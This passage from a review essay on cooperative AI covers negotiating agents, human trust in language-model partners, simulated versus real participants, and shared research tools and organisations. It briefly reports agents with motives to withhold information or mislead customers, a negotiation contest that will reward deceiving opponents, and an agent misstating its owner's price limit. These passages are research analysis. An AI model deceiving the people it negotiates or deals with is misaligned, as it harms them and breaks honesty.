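| **Fair, with imitation of people** | 6.32 | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| **Fair, with selfish agent** | 6.12 | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

The first two agents have the highest scores if we count only completed deals, but the lowest if we count every negotiation, because people walked away from them so often. The first agent is the standard kind that earlier researchers trained, and it would look like the best negotiator in a report that left out failed deals.

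The selfish agents had a statistically significant advantage in completed deals, but the differences between the agents' own scores are not significant when failed deals count. The table therefore doesn't show that fair agents earn more. The people who negotiated with fair agents earned significantly more on average (5.73 points, compared with 5.16 with selfish agents), and they were more satisfied.

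The selfish agent that practised with another selfish agent did much better than the other two. It learned from its uncompromising partner that demanding too much can leave it with nothing. Its joint score of 12.09 points was the highest of all six agents, although its objective ignored the other side's points. Changing the practice partner therefore improved joint results as much as changing the objective did.

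The ranking also depends on what happens when talks fail. In this game, both sides get 0, but a real seller may have another buyer. Suppose the agent's owner could get *v* points elsewhere after a failed negotiation, and everyone still behaved the same way. The standard selfish agent would then average 5.58 + 0.198*v*, and the fair agent that practised with another fair agent would average 6.04 + 0.06*v*. The selfish agent would score higher if *v* were more than about 3.3. Researchers should therefore report what each side gets if there is no deal, as well as how often talks fail.

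### People and language models

*When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how people treat the same language model under different labels. Thirty people aged 18 to 29 played three matches of 50 rounds, with the same payoffs as the fishing game. The researchers described the opponent as a person in one match, a rule-based program in another and a language-model agent in the third, but GPT-4 Turbo made the decisions in all three, instructed to maximise its own score. In the match against the supposed person, an experimenter pretended to play in another room.

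People cooperated in 54.0 per cent of rounds with the supposed person, 47.5 per cent with the supposed rule-based program and 47.7 per cent with the declared language model. They also took about 14 per cent longer to decide with the supposed person than with the declared language model.

The label probably caused the initial difference, but it may not account for all of it. GPT-4 Turbo saw the results of each round and could respond to them, so people who began more generously may have received more cooperation. Using an opponent with a fixed strategy would have separated the effect of the label from the effect of the model's responses. The sample was also small, and the average combines different reactions. Men cooperated less with the supposed rule-based program (42.4 per cent) than women did (52.7 per cent).

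Wang and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 1,152 people, to test whether language models can overcome this reluctance to cooperate with machines. Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Partners exchanged messages twice before each decision. In the main part of the experiment, the researchers told participants truthfully whether their partners were humans or machines.

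People cooperated about as much with fair agents as with other people, but significantly less with both selfish and cooperative agents. Yet they rated the cooperative agents, which always kept their promises, as more trustworthy than human partners. Some participants predicted that other people would reciprocate the cooperative agents' cooperation, while others predicted that people would take advantage of it.

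Fair agents sometimes broke their promises, and people cooperated most with agents that did so occasionally. This doesn't show that occasional cheating makes people cooperate, because the three personas also differed in their messages and reasoning. A better test would give agents the same persona and messages but vary how many promises they break. People also broke promises to fair agents more often than promises to humans, although they reached more agreements with the agents.

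An agent can draw more cooperation from people and still produce a worse joint result. Suppose that in the fishing game people cooperate 40 per cent of the time with an agent that always cooperates, and 55 per cent of the time with a fair agent that cooperates 70 per cent of the time. If the players choose independently, their average earnings are as follows.

| | Agent earns | Person earns | Joint earnings |
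|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 1.2 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| **Fair** | 2.1 | 2.9 | 5.0 |

I made up these rates to illustrate the point. The fair agent gets more cooperation from people and earns more for its owner, but the agent that always cooperates earns more for people and more in total. A company choosing a negotiator would probably pick the fair agent, and a public service might reasonably pick the other.

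Other experiments suggest that reactions to machines depend on the people and the game. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States in single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, whereas the Japanese participants treated both alike. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people who faced an AI instead of a human made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games.

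People sometimes have positive expectations of language models. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) used a guessing contest in which each player tries to pick a number equal to a set fraction of the average. If everyone expects everyone else to reason perfectly, they all choose zero. People chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against humans, and those who chose zero cited the models' reasoning ability and, unexpectedly, their willingness to cooperate. The contest isn't a social dilemma, so it doesn't show whether people with these expectations would cooperate with the model or try to exploit it.

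### High scores with little teamwork

Even players who share a goal can get a good result without working together. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how much teammates rely on each other's actions and applies it to Overcooked, a game where two players make onion soup and receive the same reward.

The method describes each action by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. For example, one player puts an onion on the counter, and an onion must be there before another player can pick it up. If one player's action creates a condition that the other's later action requires, the pair of actions counts as an interdependence.

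Passing an onion back and forth would create many such pairs without helping anyone. Biswas and colleagues therefore count an interdependence as constructive only if the object ends up contributing to the goal, the giver does not get it back in the same state, and the receiver has not held it in that state before. It would count if one player put an onion on the counter and the other put it in a soup that they served.

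The researchers tested four agents that others had designed to work with unfamiliar partners. They recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot. In one kitchen, players had to pass items to each other to make soup, while in the other, either player could make it alone. Teams' rewards correlated strongly with constructive interdependence when passing was necessary (0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but much less strongly when it was optional (0.19).

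In the kitchen where passing was optional, a pair of COLE agents and a pair of HSP agents each earned a reward of 120, but the COLE pair averaged 10.23 constructive interdependences and the HSP pair only 1.82. With human partners in the same kitchen, the four agents failed to act on 70 to 98 per cent of people's attempts to start an exchange. A person can make up for an unresponsive agent by doing more of the work, and the reward does not measure how the work was divided.

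A low interdependence score doesn't always mean poor coordination. Two cooks who agree to use separate pots may be coordinating well and still have no exchanges to count. When Biswas and colleagues added constructive interdependence to the training reward, agents learned to create more of it, but their task performance stayed about the same. The extra exchanges might still matter to a person who wants a responsive partner.

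Researchers would have to change what counts as constructive to apply the measure to mixed motives. Biswas and colleagues study players who share a goal, so they can ask whether an object contributed to it. In a negotiation, a concession may help one side and hurt the other. Researchers would need to record how each interdependence changes each player's payoff from what that player could have achieved without it. They could then separate exchanges that benefit both players from those that benefit one at the other's expense.

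A measure of interdependence would also have to count what players choose not to do. In the original version of Coins, a player who leaves a coin of the partner's colour gives up 1 point and saves the partner 2. Two players who always do this cooperate perfectly, yet they would score zero for interdependence because neither performs an action that the other's action requires. A revised measure could count the coins each player could easily have taken but left for the partner, with some allowance for coins missed through clumsiness.

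### What to measure and report

Each measure in these experiments misses something that another would catch.

| Measure | What to record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Own payoff** | Average over all interactions, including failed deals | Harm to the partner |
| **Joint payoff** | Total for both parties, if their points are comparable | A very unequal division |
| **Fairness** | Gap between the parties, and what the worse-off party gets | An equal result that is bad for both |
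| **Agreement rate** | Share of negotiations that end in a deal | An agent that accepts any terms |
| **Trust** | Ratings, and whether people take a risk on the agent's promises | People who trust an agent and exploit it |
| **Preference** | Whether people choose to deal with the agent again | People who like an agent because it is easy to exploit |

People may not prefer the agent that performs best, even when both players share a score. When few targets were available in the game that Mayer and colleagues designed, the agent that ignored the person's intentions had the best average team score. But it was the least popular agent, chosen in only 20 per cent of comparisons. People preferred agents whose individual scores were closer to their own, perhaps because they wanted to contribute.

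A minimum standard for reporting these experiments should therefore include:

- **The task:** the payoffs for each outcome (including no deal), the number of rounds, whether people knew which would be the last, and whether they could send messages
- **The agent:** its objective or full prompt, the model version, and the partners it trained with
- **The participants:** how many people took part and where, how the researchers recruited and paid them, whom the researchers excluded, and what people believed about their partner
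- **The results:** both parties' payoffs with and without failed deals, the failure rate, the size of the gap between the parties, and margins of error
- **Behaviour:** how often each side cooperated, and how it responded when the other cooperated or defected
- **People's views:** ratings of the agent, and a choice between dealing with it again and a realistic alternative

Researchers should also pair people with each other under the same rules. Crandall and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did this, so we can tell whether low cooperation in their studies came from the machine or from the game. The Coins and negotiation studies had no such comparison. Adding these human pairs is the most expensive part of the proposed standard because it requires more participants. Most of the other results can come from records that experimenters already keep.

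## Whether simulated people can stand in for real ones

Many researchers use language models as simulated participants because recruiting people is slow and expensive. In their study of imperfect cooperation, Cohen and colleagues ran 2,000 conversations between language models but only 290 with people.

### The case for simulation

Simulation also lets researchers vary traits that they can't change in a real person. They can write a shy character and an outgoing one, for example, and put both through the same negotiation a hundred times. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) lists other uses, such as finding confusing instructions before an experiment starts and choosing the most promising of many designs.

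Language models reproduce many findings about people. Hullman and colleagues cite work by Cui and colleagues, who simulated 156 published studies and reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects, depending on the model. They also cite Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,000 people and built a simulated version of each. The simulated versions matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later.

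But Cui and colleagues' models also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant with people. Suppose researchers simulate 100 possible effects, of which 20 are real. At those rates, the simulation would produce significant results for about 16 of the real effects and 66 of the other 80. Only about a fifth of its significant results would be right, no better than picking effects at random.

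The two rates may come from different models, and the original studies may have missed some real effects. The predicted size of an effect is more informative than its significance, since simulated and human effect sizes correlated at roughly 0.5 and 0.85 in two large collections of studies, but the simulations usually exaggerated the effects.

### The same conversations with and without people

Most of those studies were surveys or experiments in which nobody had to bargain. Cohen and colleagues tested simulation where interests partly conflict, using five scenarios. Two were the salary negotiations described earlier, one with room for a trade that helps both sides (low stakes) and one without (high stakes). In the other three, the AI had a motive to withhold information:

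- **Benefits:** A sales agent knows that a mid-range laptop would suit the customer but wants to sell a more expensive one.
- **Public Image:** An entrepreneur's assistant wants to arrange a collaboration with somebody who doesn't share the entrepreneur's interests.
- **Emotion:** A health organisation's agent knows that travel restrictions are stricter than the public believes and wants to prevent panic.

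These names follow the paper's main text, but the appendix swaps the last two, so it isn't certain which results belong to which story.

Cohen and colleagues varied five attributes of the AI:

- **Transparency:** whether the other party sometimes sees the AI's private reasoning
- **Warmth:** how friendly and polite it is
- **Expertise:** how much it knows about the subject
- **Adaptability:** how readily it changes its approach to suit its partner
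- **Theory of mind:** how well it works out what its partner believes and wants

All five were high in the baseline, and one was low in each of the other settings. GPT-4o played both sides of the simulated conversations, and each simulated person was high or low in extraversion and in agreeableness. The paper reports ten conversations for each combination, which would give 1,000 or 1,200, depending on whether the baseline counts as a sixth setting. It doesn't explain how the total reached 2,000.

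The real participants, recruited online in the United States, talked to an AI with the same settings. Each answered a personality questionnaire and then took part in one scenario for up to 20 turns.

A language model scored the conversations in both studies. For the negotiations, it recorded whether the parties made a deal, how many points they earned, and how well they built on each other's ideas. For the other scenarios, it scored truthfulness, secrets kept, knowledge gained, financial benefit and whether the parties achieved their goals. Other software measured emotion and empathy in the wording. The real participants also rated the AI and the conversation.

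Cohen and colleagues then used a program that searches the data for a network of causes and effects. For example, it might draw an arrow from transparency to points, with a positive or negative weight for the strength of the effect. They reported weights above 0.1 or below -0.1. The table shows some of the main results.

| Scenario | Main influences in simulation | Effects of transparency with real people |
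|---|---|---|
| **High-stakes hiring** | Extraversion raised points and the number of deals; agreeableness lowered both | Lower points but no fewer deals; lower ratings for expertise and resolving conflict |
| **Low-stakes hiring** | Both traits raised most conversation scores; agreeableness lowered points | Higher points; lower ratings for truthfulness and achieving goals |
| **Benefits** | Transparency lowered truthfulness, knowledge gained and financial benefit | The same three scores rose; people's own ratings of truthfulness fell |
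| **Public Image** | Extraversion raised financial benefit; most other effects were weak or moderate | The model's score for achieving goals rose; people's own rating fell slightly |
| **Emotion** | Transparency and adaptability strongly raised the matching communication scores | Both ratings of achieving goals rose; people's ratings of truthfulness fell |

Personality mattered most in the hiring simulations, where the AI's attributes had little effect. With real people, the AI's attributes mattered most in all five scenarios, and transparency had the strongest effects. In the Benefits scenario, transparency was also the strongest influence in simulation, but its effects were nearly the reverse of those with real people. A shop that relied on the simulation might have hidden its sales agent's reasoning to make conversations more truthful, and could have made them less truthful.

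Cohen and colleagues describe the larger effects as "strong" or "moderate" and don't convert them into dollars or negotiation points. They also don't make clear whose points changed. The two sides' scores in the high-stakes negotiation add up to a fixed total, so if transparency lowered one side's points without preventing deals, it must have raised the other's.

### Why the results diverged

Part of the difference comes from how the two studies handled personality. The simulated candidates had instructions to behave in certain ways. For example, an introverted candidate's profile said that the character "tends to avoid social interactions" and might seem distant. Such a character predictably scored lower for warmth. For the real participants, a questionnaire only measured their existing personalities, and they were free to act out of character.

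The real participants also varied little in agreeableness. Of the 290, 265 scored high and 25 low, with only two low scorers in the Emotion scenario. The study could therefore have missed a large effect of agreeableness. Extraversion was more evenly spread, with 118 high and 172 low, and it had moderate to strong effects in the hiring negotiations with people. So the study doesn't show that personality is unimportant in real negotiations.

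The study was also small, with 58 participants per scenario. The plan called for 13 people in each of the two groups testing transparency and 8 per group for the other attributes. A simple comparison between two groups of 13 would detect a medium-sized effect only about 23 per cent of the time. The usual target is 80 per cent, which requires about 64 people per group. Combining all five scenarios would provide roughly that many for transparency, but Cohen and colleagues analysed the scenarios separately.

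Small samples also produce more false links. If two things are unrelated, a sample of 58 people will show a correlation stronger than 0.1 in either direction about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for 400 simulated conversations. The program's weights aren't simple correlations, but the same problem applies, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't provide the usual significance tests. But chance could have affected the results for both personality and transparency, so it doesn't easily explain why transparency stood out in every scenario.

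The most convincing result is that people rated a transparent AI as less truthful in four of the five scenarios. In two of these, Benefits and Emotion, the language model rated the transparent AI as more truthful. People may have been right to be suspicious, since the AI's reasoning could reveal a motive to mislead them. GPT-4o had nothing to lose when it played the customer, and the simulated customers gave no ratings.

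The simulation also used only one family of models. Cohen and colleagues say it is still unclear how far the results apply to other families.

### Sharing apples after a shock

People and language models can also differ in how they manage a shared resource. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in Commons Harvest, one of the Melting Pot worlds. Players pick apples from six trees. Apples grow back faster when more remain on the tree, and a tree disappears permanently if a player takes its last apple.

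Each group faced a bot that constantly picked apples without regard for the future, and sudden shocks that removed some of the fruit. Each game had one, two or three shocks. In a shock, each apple on a tree with more than one apple had a 30, 50 or 70 per cent chance of disappearing. Every group played all nine combinations in order of difficulty. Only some groups could talk.

The researchers measured resilience with four indicators: the apples left, the trees left, how equally the players shared the apples, and how often each player got one. For each indicator, the score is

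(time before the shock + *F* × time of decline + *R* × time of recovery) ÷ total time,

where *F* and *R* compare the indicator with an undisturbed baseline during the decline and the recovery. The paper writes *F* and *R* as totals over time, but they have to be averages for an undisturbed game to score 1.

For example, suppose a shock comes at step 50 of a 250-step game, and the number of apples declines until step 100 and then recovers. If it averages 60 per cent of the baseline during the decline and 80 per cent during the recovery, the score is (50 + 30 + 120) ÷ 250, or 0.8. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four indicators, which gives the lowest more weight. Three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.3 give an overall score of 0.6, whereas their ordinary average is 0.75.

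People were more resilient than the GPT-4 agents throughout. Talking helped people only a little, because they did well without it. When the agents couldn't communicate, their scores fell sharply as the shocks got worse. Communication helped them cope with several of the intermediate scenarios, but they still did badly in the hardest ones.

The agents tended to take the last apples, so their trees disappeared. In a second experiment, people played for 1,000 steps with slower regrowth. The researchers left the agents out because the agents had used up the apples within 250 steps even in the easier version. The people ended with about 25 per cent of the maximum number of apples and 60 per cent of the trees. The groups that could talk scored above 0.79 in all nine scenarios.

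However, the resilience score also depends on how many apples a group usually keeps. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared every group with the same baseline, calculated from all four kinds of group, because the groups behaved differently even without shocks. If the baseline is 20 apples, a group that usually keeps 40 and falls to 30 after a shock has 1.5 times the baseline, while a group that usually keeps 10 and loses none has only half the baseline. People may therefore score higher partly because they conserve apples better in general, as well as because they recover better.

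The people and the agents also had different information. The people saw the game on a screen and spoke to each other, while the agents read short descriptions of their surroundings. The experiment tested only one agent design, GPT-4 with a particular system for memory and planning. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues acknowledge this but suggest that other agents built in similar ways may have the same weaknesses. That hypothesis is reasonable, but their experiment can't test it, and a newer model might do much better.

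### Errors in both directions

Simulated people can be too selfish or too generous, so researchers can't adjust for the error with a single correction. The GPT-4 agents looked after the apples worse than people did, but several models in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* cooperated far more than people. The models also differed from one another. The small model Phi-mini-MoE briefly came close to the human cooperation rate, while Qwen-2.5-7B behaved almost as if it were following a fixed rule.

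The choice of model can therefore determine the result. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models cooperated less in social dilemmas, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between providers and between generations of models. Switching to a newer model may change how cooperative the simulated participants are, even when the behaviour of the people they represent has not changed.

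A simulation may get the overall result right for the wrong reasons. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three for real money. Each player had different private values for the colours, so trades could benefit both sides. They then gave groups of language models the same starting positions.

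In the version with three colours, groups of people achieved 59 per cent of the greatest possible gain and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62 per cent, but they traded differently. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered, and others often refused, whereas GPT-4o tended to offer more chips than it asked for, and the other agents usually accepted. A developer who looked only at the totals would mistake GPT-4o for a good substitute for a human trader. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, didn't match the human totals, reaching only 42 to 45 per cent across the versions.

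Varied behaviour doesn't prove realism either. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), five agents negotiated a regulation for up to 15 turns, after which an authority would settle anything still in dispute. When the agents had no structured notes on the negotiation, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement. In one scenario, agents using DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning on took a different path in every run and softened their positions in 93 per cent of runs, yet none of the 15 runs reached agreement.

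When the agents kept short notes on concessions and open issues, most runs succeeded, and Gemini agents agreed in 43 of 45. That isn't very realistic either, since real negotiations over US regulations reach full consensus about a third of the time. Andric had no human participants and took the one-third figure from earlier research on different disputes, so the comparison is rough. But it's hard to think of a group of people who would almost never agree without notes and almost always agree with them.

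The clearest evidence that such errors can change a benchmark score comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) took a benchmark in which an AI agent helps simulated customers with flights and shopping orders, and had 451 people play the customers in the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with some.

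The simulated customers were too easy to help. They supplied all the details at once, were polite in situations where people got annoyed, and rarely blamed the agent for its mistakes. GPT-4o was polite in 49 per cent of its turns, compared with 15.3 per cent for people. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's instructions to make it more realistic, some of its behaviour improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

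Customers and agents in that benchmark mostly want the same thing, except in disputes over fees and refunds. The effect could be larger in a negotiation, where a customer who reveals everything at once gives away their bargaining position. *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (2026) points out that most checks of simulated users involve one person and one assistant, so there is less evidence about larger groups.

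### What simulation can be used for

The evidence supports using simulated people to find faults in an experiment, explore many designs cheaply and choose which to test with real people. It doesn't support using them alone to estimate how often real people will cooperate with an agent, or how they will react to a change such as greater transparency.

Researchers can also combine simulated and real participants. Suppose they want to know how many points real candidates would earn against a new hiring agent. They simulate 5,000 candidates, who average 4,000 points. They also recruit 200 real people and simulate each of them. The people average 3,500 points and their simulated versions 4,100, so the simulation is 600 points too high. Subtracting 600 from 4,000 gives a corrected estimate of 3,400. This is lower than the 200 people's average because their simulated versions scored higher than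 the 5,000 simulated candidates, which suggests that the 200 were a slightly high-scoring group.

This method, called statistical calibration, can save money if the simulation predicts differences between people well. Suppose real and simulated scores both have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1,000 points. If the gaps between people and their simulated versions have a standard deviation of 600, the estimate is about as precise as one from 500 people without simulation. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 1,200, it is as precise as one from about 135 people, so the researchers would do better to ignore the simulation and use their 200 real people alone. Those 200 must also represent the population the researchers want to study. Hullman and colleagues prefer calibration for testing hypotheses because its assumptions are explicit, whereas a good match in one experiment doesn't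 guarantee a good match in the next.

### A check for shared benchmarks

A benchmark with simulated partners could rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose two players in a stag hunt each get 4 if both hunt the stag, a player who hunts it alone gets nothing, and anyone who hunts hares gets 2. If simulated partners hunt the stag 80 per cent of the time, an agent that always hunts the stag averages 3.2 and beats one that always hunts hares. With real people who hunt the stag only 28.5 per cent of the time, the same agent averages 1.14 and does worse than the hare hunter. These rates are roughly those from the prisoner's dilemma study, and people may be more trusting in a stag hunt. The ranking is still wrong whenever the simulated rate is above 50 per cent and the true rate is below it.

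Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents widely with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. For tests of partial cooperation, that set should also include different degrees of conflict. A shared benchmark should require four things:

- **The same conditions:** People and simulated participants face the same agents, with the same payoffs and information.
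- **Separate comparisons:** The report compares results, behaviour (such as offers, refusals and broken promises) and people's own ratings, without combining them into one score.
- **The same conclusions:** The ranking of agents and the direction of any claimed effect hold with people.
- **More than one simulator:** Designers try several models, and don't use the same human conversations to improve a simulator and to test it.

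The number of people needed depends on the claim. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 63.6 and 77.8 per cent requires about 160 conversations of each kind. Telling apart two agents that succeed in 60 and 65 per cent of conversations, with the same chance of success, requires about 1,500 with each agent. Most benchmark designers couldn't afford that many, so they should treat close rankings as ties. Designers who can't afford any human participants can still publish their benchmark's scores as results about how agents deal with language models.

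## What shared tools and organisations have achieved

Few benchmark designers can afford thousands of conversations with real people, but several groups together might. Organisations can arrange that sharing, maintain software, run contests and train researchers. A pluralist would reply that good researchers do all this anyway within their own fields. Shared tools for studying cooperation go back to about 1980, so we can check that claim against some history.

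### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of a contest between computer programs that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the fishing game. Fourteen programs were entered, and each played 200 rounds against every other. Tit-for-tat, one of the simplest, earned the highest total. Axelrod then circulated the results, with an analysis of why some programs had done badly, and invited new entries. He received 62, and tit-for-tat won again.

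Axelrod shared only a payoff table, some rules and a record of what happened. The contest has probably lasted because this is enough for anyone with a computer to rerun it. Tit-for-tat became a standard opponent for new agents. Crandall and colleagues included versions of it among the 25 algorithms they compared in 2018, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's course asks students to describe the properties of "Copycat", a tit-for-tat character in an online game.

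The second tournament is modest evidence that sharing affects what researchers do, because the entrants could design their programs around the lessons of the first. But a tournament only finds a strategy that does well against one set of opponents. Tit-for-tat never earns more than its partner in a match. It won because enough of the other programs rewarded cooperation, and it would have come last in a tournament full of defectors.

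Prizes can also cause problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* discusses how to reward entrants. If only first place wins a prize, an entrant gains by giving up 1 point to make its closest rival lose 2. The contest is then close to pure conflict, even if every game in it has mixed motives.

### Colored Trails

In 2004, Barbara Grosz, Sarit Kraus and others introduced Colored Trails, a research game richer than the prisoner's dilemma, which has only two moves. Players cross a board of coloured squares towards a goal and pay a chip of the matching colour for each step. They often start without the chips they need, so they trade. Researchers can change how much the players depend on each other by changing the board and the chips. People and computer agents can play together.

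Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, describe Colored Trails as one of the first test environments for mixed groups of people and agents. They say it led to a family of games for studying negotiation and coalition formation. Researchers needed such an environment because testing new agents on people in real use can cause practical and ethical problems.

Some of the findings that Gal and Grosz review came from research with this game. For example, agents that allowed for people's altruism and selfishness negotiated better than agents that followed equilibrium strategies. People also trusted computer agents as much as they trusted other people, but treated the agents less fairly.

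Colored Trails never became a common benchmark. It was a kit for building games, so two studies that used it could have different boards, payoffs and rules. Gal and Grosz mention competitions based on two other negotiation platforms, Genius and IAGO, but none based on Colored Trails. The organisers of an annual contest have to set common tasks and scoring, and participants have a reason to return.

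### Sixteen years of negotiation contests

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run since 2010. Its organisers provide the software, the issues to negotiate and each side's private preferences, and entrants write agents that negotiate with one another. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag et al., 2026) reports that the competition had 7 participants in its first year and has had more than 850 in total. In 2025, 142 researchers in 42 teams competed for just 2,500 euros in prize money. The organisers publish the code of every agent.

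The best evidence that this sharing produced progress comes from the supply-chain league, where agents run factories that buy materials and sell goods. From 2020 until 2025, every finalist could beat the previous year's winner. This result is much more informative than a growing number of entrants, because the old and new agents competed directly. They could do so only because the organisers kept the old agents and a stable game to run them in.

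The pattern began to break in 2025, when the 2024 winner of one track still had the top score and only one new agent beat the 2024 winner of the other. In the first track, the four best scores ranged from 1.0892 to 1.0915, a difference of about 0.2 per cent. The contest may be becoming less able to distinguish between good agents.

Aydoğan and colleagues also note that, for the second year in a row, the winners relied on rules of thumb suited to the game instead of complex models of their opponents. The progress therefore probably came from entrants studying earlier entries rather than importing better methods from the rest of AI, which means much of it is due to the contest itself. But rules of thumb that suit one simulated market may be of little use in a real market.

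ANAC has also measured joint results for longer than newer benchmarks have. According to *ChargingBoul* (2025), an entrant's account of the 2022 contest, the organisers judged agents by their own utility and by social welfare, the sum of both sides' utilities. The main league in 2025 used each agent's own utility and "Nash distance", which is how far a deal falls from the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal.

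In the low-stakes salary negotiation described earlier, if failing to agree is worth nothing to either side, that best deal is August 1 and 115,000 dollars, where the product of the two sides' points is 3,900 × 4,500. For June 15 and 110,000 dollars, the product is only 3,600 × 3,600. Doubling the candidate's points would double every product and leave the best deal unchanged, although the distance from the best deal still depends on the scale. The weight *w* and the selfishness level don't have the advantage of staying the same when one side's points are rescaled.

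Other researchers disagree about how much the contest has achieved. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) calls it a critical driver of progress in automated negotiation and credits its shared framework with making results reproducible and comparable. *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024) considers its tasks relatively simple and points out that most of the agents, including winners, follow hand-written rules. Even so, that paper tests its method on ANAC's 50 negotiation problems, which is a good sign that the problems are useful to people outside the contest.

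Research on negotiation remained divided despite the contest. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes two largely separate ecosystems, each with its own platform and way of scoring. One is built around ANAC. In the other, researchers train agents on written negotiations, as Chawla and colleagues did with their books, hats and balls. A third line of work tests language models. The paper finds no earlier study that compared hand-written, trained and language-model negotiators under one protocol in a market where agents have to find partners.

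For years nobody compared the kinds of negotiating agent to find out which works best, though someone choosing one for a shop would want to know. This is one of the better examples of the harm that separation between research communities can do. It also shows the limits of a shared tool, because a second community grew up without using ANAC, which was available throughout with free software and published code.

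A contest also directs what people work on. Aydoğan and colleagues say a future league will reward agents both for the deals they make and for how well they deceive their opponents. The aim is to study deception and ways to counter it, but the entrants will also get better at deceiving.

### A standard for messages

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which began in 1996, tried to standardise the messages agents send each other. Its format labels every message with a purpose, such as "inform", "request", "propose" or "refuse". FIPA also specified standard sequences of messages. In one, a buyer's agent calls for proposals, the sellers' agents make offers or refuse, and the buyer's agent accepts one offer and rejects the rest. Free software such as JADE helped universities and companies build agents that followed the standard. In 2005 FIPA became part of IEEE, an engineering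 association that maintains technical standards.

FIPA defined its messages by what the sender believes and wants. For example, an agent should send "inform" only if it believes the content. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected to definitions of this kind in 1998, because an outside observer can't check what an agent believes and so can't tell whether it complies.

The objection matters most when interests conflict. In the used-car example, the seller's agent could claim, in a correctly labelled message, that its owner won't take less than 8,700 dollars when the real limit is 8,000. A common format lets the two agents negotiate but gives neither a reason to be honest.

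Outside research, FIPA's standard never became the usual way for programs to communicate. Developers of online services mostly adopted simpler web formats, and developers of language-model agents have written new protocols. A message standard is useful only if other people's software follows it too, whereas Axelrod's game needed no cooperation from industry.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation, the main organisation devoted to this subject, followed directly from the proposal by Dafoe and colleagues. Its founders announced it in *Nature* in May 2021, with a commitment of 15 million dollars from a Swiss nonprofit, the Center on Emerging Risk Research. The foundation's website now lists the funder as Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation's trustees include Dafoe and a grantmaking officer at the funder.

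By December 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation had listed 12 grants totalling roughly $3.1 million. The first major grant gave $500,000 to a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, and the original funder promised the laboratory another $3 million. Vincent Conitzer, who leads the laboratory, and Caspar Oesterheld set out a research agenda in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. They argue that advanced AI agents differ from the players that game theorists usually study, and that these differences create new problems and new ways to cooperate.

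Four of the 12 grants, worth about 1.2 million dollars, paid at least partly for tests or measures:

- the 2023 Melting Pot contest (134,175 dollars)
- a benchmark for language models that converse with people (450,000 dollars)
- a project on measuring cooperation among competing algorithms (347,424 dollars)
- work on how norms emerge among self-interested agents, including new test environments (293,574 dollars)

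The third of these is the closest to the measurement questions raised earlier. It aims to score outcomes, so that an agent gets credit for being good at promoting others' welfare as well as for caring about it. A later grant funds work on measuring agents' ability to coerce others, partly because the same ability can make honest commitments credible.

The foundation also trains people. Its free online course has a section on cooperative agents with four and a half hours of required work. It received 177 applications for its first PhD fellowships, in 2025, and 240 for the 2026 fellowships, for which it chose 14 fellows. It also supported a three-month programme in Cape Town that accepted 10 fellows, about 1% of applicants.

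These figures show what the foundation did and how many people were interested, but not what difference it made. In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, Tilli (2025) acknowledges that many funded projects had not finished and that it was too early to judge their long-term effects. One early sign she gives is that 74 per cent of people at the 2024 summer school said it had increased their motivation to work in cooperative AI. That is encouraging, but people who travel to a summer school on a subject are already keen on it, and their survey answers may not predict what they do.

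The foundation's activity has also been uneven. It lists seven online seminars between January and May 2022, then none until June 2025, and about one a month since. It appointed its first chief executive only in September 2026.

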